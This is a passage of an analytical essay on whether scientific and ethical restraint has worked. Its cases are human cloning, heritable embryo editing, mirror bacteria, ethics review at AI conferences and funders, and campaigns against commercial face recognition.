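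Governments responded quickly. President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning within two weeks and asked private laboratories to hold off. Britain made it a crime in 2001 to place a cloned embryo in a woman, and dozens of other countries passed bans. The U.S. House of Representatives voted for a ban in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate never passed one, mainly because senators disagreed about whether scientists should be allowed to clone embryos for research. Critics objected that a cloned child would grow up in the shadow of an older twin, that parents would treat the child as a product, and that most attempts would end in miscarriage, deformity or death.

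People who think restraint works often point out that nobody is known to have cloned a person in the almost 30 years since. But the technical obstacle has only partly gone. Primates proved much harder to clone than sheep, and scientists in Shanghai did not announce the first two monkeys cloned by Dolly's method until January 2018.

Those monkeys were cloned from the cells of a fetus. The team put 79 embryos into 21 surrogates, which led to six pregnancies and two healthy infants. When the team used cells from adult monkeys, 42 surrogates had 22 pregnancies and two live births, and both infants soon died. Copying an existing person would require adult cells, so at those rates a clinic could recruit 42 women and have no surviving child. In 2024 a Chinese team reported a healthy cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than two years, but it too came from fetal cells and was the only survivor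 among the 11 embryos the team transferred.

The ethical objection to human cloning is partly an objection to its failure rate. Companies clone pet dogs for about $50,000 each, even though many of the embryos fail, because customers and the law tolerate failures in dogs. The same failure rate rules out human cloning only because people refuse to accept dead newborns and dangerous pregnancies. Better technique would therefore remove that part of the objection, as it did with pig organs, but leave the concerns about identity and parental control.

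Demand for cloning children is also weak. Infertile couples can usually have a child by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) or with donated eggs or sperm, and most people who want a genetic child want one related to both partners. Laboratories had a better reason to clone human embryos because they wanted stem cells that matched a patient, but Yamanaka's method of turning skin cells into stem cells was simpler. Ian Wilmut, who had led the Dolly project, said in 2007 that he would drop his plans to clone human embryos and pursue Yamanaka's method instead. A group in Oregon did obtain stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, but by then few laboratories needed them. If Yamanaka's method had not worked, many more people would have spent those years getting better at the first steps of human cloning.

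A few people wanted to clone a child despite the objections. In the early 2000s two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, announced plans to do it, and a company linked to a religious sect claimed to have succeeded. None of them produced any evidence. Other scientists' disapproval may have mattered, because it left the attempts to people without the skills of the Roslin or Shanghai groups. Still, the record can't show that bans would hold if cloning were safe and many people wanted it. At present poor technique, lack of demand and the law all work against human cloning, and removing any one of them would probably not be enough to bring it about.

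### Heritable embryo editing

Embryo editing is a better test, because the technique has been improving quickly and some people badly want it. Editing a fertilised egg changes every cell that grows from it, including the future child's eggs or sperm, so descendants inherit the change. Critics object that mistakes would be inherited too, that the child can't consent, and that rich parents would start using the method to make their children taller or more intelligent.

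In December 2015 scientists from several countries met in Washington for a summit on human gene editing. David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar forty years earlier, chaired it. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed on the use. They supported laboratory research on embryos in the meantime.

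The Chinese scientist He Jiankui ignored calls for restraint. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. He had gone ahead even though the technique was poor, and the girls did not have the natural mutation he was trying to copy. Doctors also already had a safe way for couples like the twins' parents to avoid passing on HIV. The case of Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, is better evidence for restraint. In 2019 he said he planned to start pregnancies with edited embryos, but he was widely criticized and Russian officials called the plan premature. He does not appear to have gone ahead.

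In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for governments to forbid pregnancies started with edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. They included Paul Berg and two of the scientists who had developed CRISPR. In May 2025, three societies for gene and cell therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium. According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), their leaders estimated that the research needed to understand the risks would "take much more than a decade". The Center for Genetics and Society (2026), which campaigns against the practice, counts bans in more than 70 countries. In the United States, a passage of about 100 words in federal spending bills stops the FDA from considering any proposal to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Congress has attached it every year for roughly a decade.

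#### What the new editors can and can't do

Ordinary CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break. Early human embryos are bad at this and often lose part or all of a chromosome. Zimmer (2026) recounts how David Liu of Harvard and his colleagues combined a CRISPR molecule with other compounds in 2016 to make a base editor. The editor nicks only one strand and changes a single letter of DNA.

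Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University tried base editors on human embryos that nobody intended to implant. In *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (June 2026), Jerabek, Kim and colleagues compared base editing with ordinary CRISPR at the same places in the genome. They found about two dozen chromosome breaks at the targets in 23 cells from embryos treated with ordinary CRISPR. The targeted chromosomes were intact in all 117 cells they checked from base-edited embryos.

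Embryos did much better when researchers injected fertilised eggs with the finished editor protein rather than with RNA instructions for making it. Eight of the 25 embryos given the protein reached the later stages, including the one at which clinics usually implant an embryo, while none of the 19 given the RNA got past the first few cell divisions.

The version published in *Nature* that September was less reassuring. AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) reports that base editing did sometimes cause large deletions, though much less often than ordinary CRISPR. The *Nature* paper's title also no longer included the words "without chromosomal alterations", according to the reference in AZoLifeSciences' *Human Embryos Repair Single-Strand DNA Damage Reliably but Fail at Double-Strand Breaks* (2026). Egli said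 safe use in patients is not currently possible.

Another difficulty is mosaicism, in which an embryo's cells carry different edits. A fertilised egg soon copies its DNA to prepare for dividing, so an editor that arrives a day after fertilisation has to change four copies of the target gene instead of two. If it changes only three, the daughter cells will differ. Jerabek and colleagues compared single cells taken from nine embryos at the four-cell stage or later and found such differences in seven, although some more developed embryos looked uniform.

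Clinics can't easily screen out the faulty embryos, because they can safely remove only a few cells for testing. Suppose one cell in ten carries a harmful edit and the clinic tests five cells taken at random. The chance that all five look normal is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

so the test would miss the fault more often than not. In practice the cells come from the outer layer, which becomes the placenta, so they may be a poor guide to the rest of the embryo. In 2020 a report by the American and British national academies found it "difficult to envision" a method that could check every cell before implantation.

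#### Who would need it

For most couples, embryo screening already does what editing is meant to do. The clinic tests several IVF embryos and implants one without the disease. If each parent carries one faulty copy of a gene and a child gets the disease only by inheriting both, each embryo has a one in four chance of being affected. The chance that all five embryos are affected is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

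Screening fails when every embryo will inherit the condition, for example when both parents have the disease. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States would fall into this group. The 2020 academies' report gave larger estimates elsewhere, of up to 200 such couples in India for the blood disease beta thalassaemia and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease.

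Some fertility doctors see a wider use. Paula Amato of Oregon Health & Science University, who advises one of the new companies, says older women who produce only a few embryos might want to repair one instead of going through more rounds of IVF. But editing has to happen before anyone can tell which embryos are affected, so the clinic would have to edit the healthy ones too.

With so few medical cases, the larger market would be for enhancement. Max Berry, a biologist who co-founded the company Nucleostream, told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that disease was a poor first use and that most people in the room wanted a smarter baby. Editing is least able to deliver this, because intelligence depends on a great many genes, each with a small effect. Suppose an editor makes each change correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of making 50 changes without a mistake is 0.9⁵⁰,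 or about one in 200. At 99% accuracy per change it rises to 61%, but nobody knows whether the 50 changes would have the intended result. Enhancement is also the use that critics object to most.

#### The return since 2025

NPR (2025) reported in August that the entrepreneur Cathy Tie had started the first company to announce that it would try to make gene-edited babies, later named Manhattan Genomics. Reporters found similar ambitions that year at Bootstrap Bio and at Preventive, whose investors include the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after what Tie called a "co-founder conflict", and she started another company, Origin Genomics. Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that in September the new company was testing its methods on cells in New York and hoped to show that the benefits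 outweigh the risks.

Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who edited embryos at Oregon Health & Science University before joining a start-up, told Undark that in six years he had seen no sign of anyone pushing towards the clinic, and then several companies appeared in 2025. The objections had not changed in those years, and He Jiankui's prison sentence was still well known, but the tools had improved. This is what we would expect if poor technique had been keeping people away.

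Lucas Harrington, a co-founder of Preventive, says in KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* that correcting a few cells in an embryo before a disease develops is far easier than correcting billions afterwards. He once estimated that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand dollars, whereas gene therapies for adults often cost millions.

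But politics changed at the same time. NPR reported that some observers expected the Trump administration, which favours deregulation and IVF, to loosen the American rules. That prospect may have attracted investors as much as the new gene editors did. Before it closed, Manhattan Genomics was campaigning to change the spending provision, which suggests that its founders expected the law to stop them even once the technique was good enough.

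No company is known to have started a pregnancy, so the return has so far been limited to the laboratory. Some companies have looked abroad. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive was considering the United Arab Emirates, but according to the news digest AllSides, Harrington replied that the company does only laboratory research and does not work with patients. A founder of Bootstrap Bio has talked about testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Origin Genomics says it will work only in the United States. If a company perfects its methods in America and then moves its clinical work to a permissive country, that would be a clear case of displacement.

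Patents impose another restraint, which critics of research seldom discuss. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses base editing and a related method called prime editing, told Undark that its written licences forbid any use in human embryos that would produce heritable changes. A company that wanted to make such changes would need to renegotiate, invent its own editor or work where the patents do not apply. Universities do not need such a licence for their own research.

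That research has continued openly, as the 2015 summit intended. A team led by the University of Cambridge (2026) used base editing to study a gene that human embryos need for development, mainly with money from the Wellcome charity. The ban on federal money for experiments that destroy embryos still applies, and Egli's project drew on other sources. IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) reports that the Czech institute's technology transfer office paid for the first two years and a related foundation then took over. The study's first author, Štěpán Jeřábek, says the aim was to understand how embryos repair DNA, not to develop a way of modifying people.

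Even so, both kinds of research bring clinical use closer. Alexis Komor, a scientist in San Diego who was not involved in the Columbia work, said "the cat's out of the bag" in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. Egli expects the study to discourage misuse because it documents the risks. The study may well deter clinics from using today's editors while also bringing clinical use closer, because companies can learn from it which faults they have to fix.

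For now, embryo editing is too unsafe for a careful company in any country to try it in the clinic, and US law would stop any company from doing so in the United States. The moratorium calls have probably helped to keep such laws in place. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the American provision has "held a line" and allowed time for debate. The provision has not yet been tested by a technique that works. That test will come if someone solves mosaicism, and estimates of when that could happen vary widely. Berry thought a well-funded team working abroad could implant edited embryos within 12 to 24 months, Amato said in June 2025 that the technology was three to five years from being ready, and the gene therapy societies expect to need more than ten years.

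### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. It should work much like an ordinary one, since the laws of chemistry are almost the same for both forms.

A mirror bacterium might multiply inside a person, an animal or a plant without setting off the usual defences, because immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and enzymes have to fit a molecule to break it down. The viruses that kill bacteria in nature couldn't infect it, and few predators could digest it. If it escaped, it might spread through soil and water with little to stop it.

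For years most biologists treated building a mirror cell as an interesting challenge. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation funded a group that included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, to work towards one. Adamala later studied the risks with other scientists and decided to stop. In December 2024 she and 37 colleagues published a warning in *Science* and a technical report of about 300 pages. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence shows them to be safe, and asked funders not to pay for attempts. They said they knew of no one still trying to make them.

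In July 2026 the U.S. government agreed with the scientists' warning and included the "creation of mirror organisms" in its ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research. This came about 19 months after the warning, and mirror bacteria had not featured in the earlier dispute over pathogens, so the scientists almost certainly put the subject on the agenda. The ban only restricts funding. As 虎嗅网 reported in September, no government had yet passed a law against creating mirror life.

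This looks like restraint at its most effective, because the people best placed to do the work gave it up before anybody forced them to. Adamala had even held a grant for it. But the authors themselves thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, and nobody could yet make even an ordinary bacterium from scratch. A scientist who gives up such a distant goal loses little in the short run, and laboratories that build artificial cells can continue with normal molecules. Very few people were pursuing mirror bacteria before the warning, so the statement that nobody is pursuing them now is little evidence of how many would otherwise have done so.

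Some scientists doubt the danger because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium, so it might starve outside a laboratory. Immune systems might also detect it even if their usual means of detection failed. Scientists who want to prevent its creation reply that some nutrients have no handedness, and that a mirror version of a bacterium that lives on sunlight and carbon dioxide would need very little else. These questions are hard to settle without making the organism, though scientists can test how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules.

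Others accept that the danger could be real but think it is too early for a ban. 虎嗅网 describes scientists as divided on the question. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, compared a ban to outlawing the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. But the transistor had enormous uses that no other device could match, and nobody has identified a comparable use for a living mirror bacterium.

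Mirror molecules have uses, and work on them continues with the approval of most signers of the warning. The body's enzymes can hardly break them down, so a mirror drug could last much longer in the blood. In China, Ting Zhu's laboratory has built mirror versions of the enzymes that copy DNA and RNA. A natural next step is a mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins cheaply and in quantity. Drug makers would value one, and it would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror bacterium to make.

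The American policy does not define a mirror organism or mention mirror molecules. It requires review of research that experts would expect to produce a forbidden outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", and a mirror ribosome on its own probably does not meet that threshold. Scientists can therefore keep removing the technical obstacles for good commercial reasons while respecting the ban on making a mirror organism. The return test for mirror bacteria will become possible only when most of those obstacles are gone, and by then many more laboratories will have the skills to make one.

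## Whether ethics review changes projects before they are funded or published

Scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, which nobody could yet make. Ethics review is a more routine way to object early. A panel reviews one project at a time, while the researchers still need a grant or a conference to accept their paper.

Review at this stage has two advantages over later protest. First, projects are easier to change. A team that hasn't collected its data can easily decide to recruit a wider range of people, but might need another year to do so after finishing. Critics who audit finished AI products have to persuade a company to rebuild something it already sells. Second, a review panel can hold up money or publication, which protesters usually can't. Only funders have both advantages, because researchers have usually finished most of their experiments by the time they submit a paper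 to a conference.

Ethics review may change how researchers describe a project, how they carry it out, or whether they do it at all. Most of the evidence is about descriptions, the easiest of the three to change.

### Stanford's condition on grants

American universities have boards that review research on people, but federal rules tell these boards not to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from the research. Many AI projects therefore get no ethics review. Large public funders do ask about a project's effects on society. But they ask mainly about benefits, so applicants have little reason to mention harms, as Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) point out in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*.

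In 2020 Stanford University set up an Ethics and Society Review for grants from its AI institute. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year. Applicants write a page or more on the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. The institute judges scientific merit first and sends a review panel only the proposals it wants to fund. At least two academics read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel can approve a proposal, ask for changes or recommend refusal, and the institute releases no money until the review is over.

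The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. A team building AI tutors promised to design them for classrooms with a teacher present and to test them on diverse groups of students. Another team was developing a sensor to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could misuse. The team promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper. Unlike the tutoring team's commitment to a design, this promise was mainly about what the team would write, and it would not bind a company that later sold such a sensor.

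Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small grants and heard back from 23 projects. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced their design, with a margin of error from 37% to 77%, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. If the review influenced none of the 12 projects that did not reply, the share falls to about 38%. Researchers whose proposals the panel had sent back reported an influence only slightly more often, at 67%. Writing the statement may have had most of the effect, or researchers may have been polite about a panel that might review their next application.

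The interviews support a more cautious conclusion. Of 16 researchers, four named a concrete change they had made, and two of those changes were large. One engineer, who studied well-being in buildings, said the team might reorganise the whole project around privacy. Six others expected the review to affect their projects later, and five saw no effect. The last said the panel's points might have mattered, but they concerned data the team had already collected when it applied for the grant.

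Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they had no record of what researchers thought or did before the review, and that a few had applied partly because they liked the idea of it. The interviews ended in February 2021, when several projects had barely begun, so they captured intentions more than results. A better test would compare the original proposals with the papers published years later, and do the same for a similar grant programme without a review. There should now be enough material for this, since the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million by November 2024, according to Stanford's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2024). In its letter, the institute gives examples but no new measurements, and describes the review only as "potentially leaving a lasting impact" on how teams work.

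One of those examples is a project to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. An example on the application form helped the researchers realise that someone could use their software to find poisons. They promised to monitor its use, and the panel asked for more. The researchers then consulted officials and companies, decided that existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the panel, which began work on a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The review led to unplanned work, which answers to a survey question about project design could easily omit.

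### Impact statements and ethics flags at NeurIPS

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to add a statement on the good and bad effects their work might have. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed all 1,898 published statements. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examined a sample of 300. Researchers wrote about privacy, jobs, the environment, efficiency and robustness, some in far more specific terms than others. They had little official guidance and were unsure how reviewers would judge what they wrote. The statements show what researchers were willing to say about nearly finished work, so they are poor evidence of whether the requirement changed that work.

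The following year the conference replaced the statement with a checklist, which included questions about possible harms and ways to reduce them. It also expanded its ethics reviews, which give the organisers more power than a statement does. In 2020, ethics reviewers examined 13 papers. The organisers said they rejected four because of ethical considerations and accepted seven on conditions, such as rewriting the impact statement or removing a problematic dataset. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) write in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* that the conference could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds that year, so ethics may have been only one of several reasons for the four rejections.

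*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions for ethics review. The organisers rejected one paper in the main programme on ethical grounds, because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time. They accepted eight others on conditions, and all eventually appeared. When other conferences set conditions, they often asked authors to explain their work more fully. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) reports that most of the seven papers the language technology conference accepted conditionally that year needed clarification on points such as how their authors had handled research on people.

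Whether a paper got an ethics flag depended heavily on who reviewed it. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. One flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers got flags from both. A paper flagged by one committee had about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other. That is well above the roughly 2.5% expected by chance, but authors who ignored a flag and submitted elsewhere could reasonably hope not to get another.

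Many flags were also mistaken. In 2022 reviewers flagged 419 papers in the main NeurIPS programme, and at least 103 of them had no apparent ethical problem, according to *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022). Problems were more common among papers presenting new datasets. Reviewers flagged 81 of those, and the ethics chairs confirmed problems in 31. They thought four of the papers had problems serious enough to justify rejection or conditional acceptance.

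The share of dataset papers with flags fell from 25% in 2022 to 11% in 2023. NeurIPS (2023) took this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. That may be so, but flags also depend on reviewers' habits and the wording of the form. For the same reason, the rise in the overall rate from 3.8% to 5.5% a year later (NeurIPS, 2024) doesn't show that researchers had become careless.

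No study appears to have established whether the statements, checklist or flags changed the topics researchers chose next. Because papers were flagged inconsistently, many unflagged papers are similar to flagged ones. An analyst could look for an effect of the flags by comparing what the researchers behind each group of papers worked on over the next few years.

The conference may also have encouraged other institutions to review research earlier. Luccioni and colleagues say that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford cited it as a reason for their own reviews. It can't have prompted all such efforts, since Microsoft's research division had set up an ethics review programme in 2013.

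### What authors did after a rejection

The best evidence on what researchers do, rather than what they say, comes from *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026). The team studied ICLR, another large AI conference, because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, including for rejected papers. Of 47,893 submissions, 2,498 had ethics flags. Of those, 1,857 were withdrawn or rejected, and the team found later public versions of 446. Four researchers then compared the versions by hand to see whether the later one addressed the reviewer's concern.

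| Change between versions | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that addressed the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Methods, such as data, models or tests | 5 | 1% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |

Only 17% of the papers showed a change in the research itself. Some authors had removed information that identified people, or added safety tests. The team also read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. One author told the team that reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". Only three of the 25 authors the team invited agreed to an interview, so the review histories are better evidence on this point than the interviews.

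The 17% figure could be too low for how often authors respond to justified criticism, because an author who gets a mistaken flag has nothing to fix. When two ethics reviewers read the same flagged paper at NeurIPS in 2021, both found no problem in about 35% of cases. If the same share of the 446 flags were mistaken, and all 76 papers with real changes were among the rest, the figure would rise to about 26%. The sample also leaves out accepted papers, whose authors may have had to make changes before publication.

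But the 17% figure could also overstate the effect of the flags. Projects develop between submissions, and some authors would have added a safety test anyway. Nishi and colleagues had no comparison group of unflagged papers to show how often this happens.

The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody knows how many projects researchers abandoned because of a flag. The team found no later version of 1,411 of the flagged papers. Most of these researchers may have given up for ordinary reasons, published somewhere the search missed, or still been revising. If flags had led researchers to drop even one in ten of these projects, that would be 141 projects, nearly twice the number with real changes. If a flag made researchers abandon a harmless project, the review would have done harm.

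### Social scientists in laboratories

Erik Fisher, a social scientist at Arizona State University, tried to influence research without giving a panel power over it. He joined an engineering laboratory and talked with researchers about decisions as they made them, asking what opportunity they saw, what they were considering, what else they could do and what happened afterwards. According to a summary of the study in *Nanotechnology and Society*, he tried only to make people aware that they could decide differently, yet one researcher changed several decisions.

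Slides by Fisher on the website of CSPO, a science policy centre, describe a researcher who wanted to grow carbon nanotubes inside a fibre and could at first think of only one catalyst, ferrocene. While discussing alternatives, the researcher suggested ferrofluid, a magnetic liquid. The researcher switched to it and also changed how the laboratory disposed of waste. Fisher classed both changes as related to health, safety and the environment.

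An observer recorded these changes to experiments as they happened, so they are better evidence than survey answers. But the researcher called the ferrocene trial a "failed experiment" and said the ferrofluid was "turning out to be something". The conversation may well have prompted the idea of using ferrofluid, but the results would have been reason enough to keep using it.

The natural check is a comparison group of researchers who did not have these conversations, since people change materials for many reasons. With safety changes by only one person, though, even a good comparison group could show little. Suppose one researcher in five switches to a safer material each year without any prompting. The chance that at least one of three researchers does so is

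1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

so a single case would be unremarkable.

Fisher later extended the method to other laboratories. *STIR*, the programme's annual report (Fisher and Guston, 2012), explains that governments were pressing laboratories to consider the wider effects of their work. Another programme report, from CSPO, counts changes in how researchers talk, as well as in what they do, as signs of learning. That standard is low, since almost any good conversation would meet it. A later study that used Fisher's method, *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, distinguishes the stages more carefully: social assumptions can influence researchers without their noticing, researchers may then become aware of this, and only after that may they deliberately change their practice. Only these deliberate changes count as evidence that the method altered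 research.

### Whether small changes are enough

People who run these reviews would say they want small changes. The Stanford panel tries to reduce a project's harms without stopping it, and Bengio and colleagues describe the NeurIPS reviews as "educational, not prohibitive". It would be unfair to call a review a failure for not ending projects if it wasn't designed to end them.

This is a good reply when critics object to how research is done. If a diagnostic program misses cancer more often in Black patients, better data may fix the problem, and few people would want the team to give up. Bias is also the most common concern at Stanford's AI institute, where it came up in 80% of projects.

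The reply is weaker when the objection is to what the technology makes possible. Possible misuse came up in 61% of the projects, and design changes often can't prevent it. One Stanford team was developing software to interpret satellite images and other remote measurements for environmental work. The researchers warned that the software might work less well in some parts of the world and that authoritarian states might use it for surveillance. They promised to test it worldwide, especially in Africa, and said they themselves would apply it only to environmental problems. If the tests lead to software that works equally well everywhere, that will address the first risk but also make the software more useful for surveillance. The panel noticed that nothing would enforce the promise about misuse, but let the project go ahead without asking for a response.

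At least one panel member wanted to veto several projects in the first year. Even a veto would have denied a team only one source of funding, and Bernstein and colleagues cite this in answer to the charge that the review threatens academic freedom. A company that funds its own research and keeps the results private doesn't need a Stanford grant or a place at NeurIPS, so it can avoid ethics review tied to either.

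## Whether audits, campaigns and staff protest changed what AI companies built

Even companies that can avoid ethics review need customers, staff and the government's goodwill. Critics have used all three to pressure companies over AI they were already selling or sharing. The best-documented cases concern software that analyses faces, the photo collections used to train it, and military contracts.

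### Face analysis and the Gender Shades audit

By 2017 several large companies sold software that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested whether it worked equally well for everyone. They had reason to doubt it, because 79.6% of the people in one standard collection of face photographs and 86.2% in another had lighter skin. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and sorted them by sex and by a skin scale that dermatologists use. They then ran the photographs through products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++).

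All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. IBM's misclassified 34.7% of them, while random guessing would misclassify about half. None of the three misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Overall accuracy, which was roughly 94% for Microsoft's product, did not show this gap.

The researchers sent the companies the results before publishing them. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs. By then all three companies had released new versions of their products. The paper also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had left out.

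| Company | In the original audit? | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error for all faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

The comparison resembles difference-in-differences but has no baseline for the two unaudited companies, because nobody ran these photographs through Amazon's and Kairos's products in 2017. Assuming that both products started out as bad as IBM's, the worst of those audited, gives a rough limit on their improvement. If so, Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women would have fallen by 3.3 percentage points without an audit, and Kairos's by 12.2. IBM's fell by 17.7 points, the smallest improvement among the audited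 companies. General progress in the field could therefore explain some of the change, but probably not most of it.

Companies that know which test they face can also prepare for it. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a similar set of photographs it had assembled itself, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. But Microsoft and Megvii improved so much that it is hard to attribute their results to presentation. The audit is one of the clearest cases of outside critics changing a commercial AI product, in this case by getting companies to improve the product they already sold.

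### Better accuracy and police surveillance

Face recognition, in which software compares a face with a database to identify the person, is a different task from guessing a stranger's sex, but it had similar faults. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that many of the 189 algorithms it tested wrongly matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

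Better accuracy addresses the objection that police will arrest the wrong person, but not the fear that they will correctly identify everyone at a protest, which it may make more likely. Suppose a police force scans 100,000 faces a day and its software wrongly flags one in 1,000, or 100 people. A better version that wrongly flags one in 10,000 would cut that to ten. If the force then decides the software is good enough to scan a million faces a day, it will again wrongly flag 100 people, while scanning ten times as many faces. London's Metropolitan Police defends its live face recognition partly by citing a 2023 test that found no significant difference in accuracy by race or sex at the setting it uses.

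Campaigners in the United States wanted companies to stop selling facial recognition to the police. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them with police mugshots. Amazon disputed the test and kept selling Rekognition to police for almost two years.

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests spread across the country. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of Rekognition, which it extended indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft said on 11 June that it would not sell face recognition to US police until there was a national law governing it.

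The protests almost certainly determined the timing, because the companies acted within three weeks of the murder, while the same arguments had not changed Amazon's policy in the previous two years. The audits and campaigns probably shaped the response, since they had already made face recognition a well-known example of technology that treats Black people unfairly. The companies also had little to lose, as Microsoft said it had no US police customers for the product and Amazon had few known ones.

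Police bought most of their facial recognition software from specialist companies, which kept selling it. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he did not commit, after software that used algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing falsely matched him. Neither company joined the June announcements, nor did Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photographs from the web and let police search them. A 2022 legal settlement barred Clearview from selling access to its database to most private companies, but most police forces could still buy it.

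Even the companies that made promises kept some involvement with facial recognition. In 2023 IBM signed a £54.7 million contract for a British government biometrics system that includes face matching. A US Justice Department inventory published in early 2024 showed that the FBI was starting a project with Amazon's Rekognition. Amazon said the project did not break its pledge. Microsoft went further in one respect, and in 2022 began withdrawing the feature that Buolamwini and Gebru had tested, along with others that estimated age and emotion.

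By early 2026, US immigration officers were identifying people in the street with a phone app called Mobile Fortify, and a government inventory listed NEC as its supplier. In January 2026 the British government announced plans to expand its fleet of police vans with live face recognition from ten to 50. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned building face databases by indiscriminately copying images from the web. It has also banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes. The United States still has no national law of the kind Microsoft said it was waiting for, though about 15 states had limited police use by the end of 2024. Some cities have banned police use, starting with San Francisco in 2019, but officers there and in Austin got round their bans by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

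The campaign stopped some sales by three companies, but police surveillance continued with other suppliers. Little business shifted to those suppliers, because they already had most of it.

### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

Critics also challenged image datasets. In 2016, Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, about ten million photographs of 100,000 people, taken from the web without their permission. DukeMTMC contained video of more than 2,000 people walking around Duke University's campus. Both disappeared from their official websites in 2019, after the artist Adam Harvey documented who was using them and the *Financial Times* reported on it. A third dataset, Tiny Images, held about 80 million thumbnails that researchers had gathered by searching the web for English nouns. MIT withdrew it in June 2020, after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane showed that the nouns included racist and sexist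 slurs.

MIT's researchers said they acted because of the offensive content. Duke said the filming had broken the terms of its ethics approval. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* only that its research challenge was over. But Microsoft acted after the criticism had begun, rather than when the challenge ended, so the end of the challenge doesn't count as a rival explanation.

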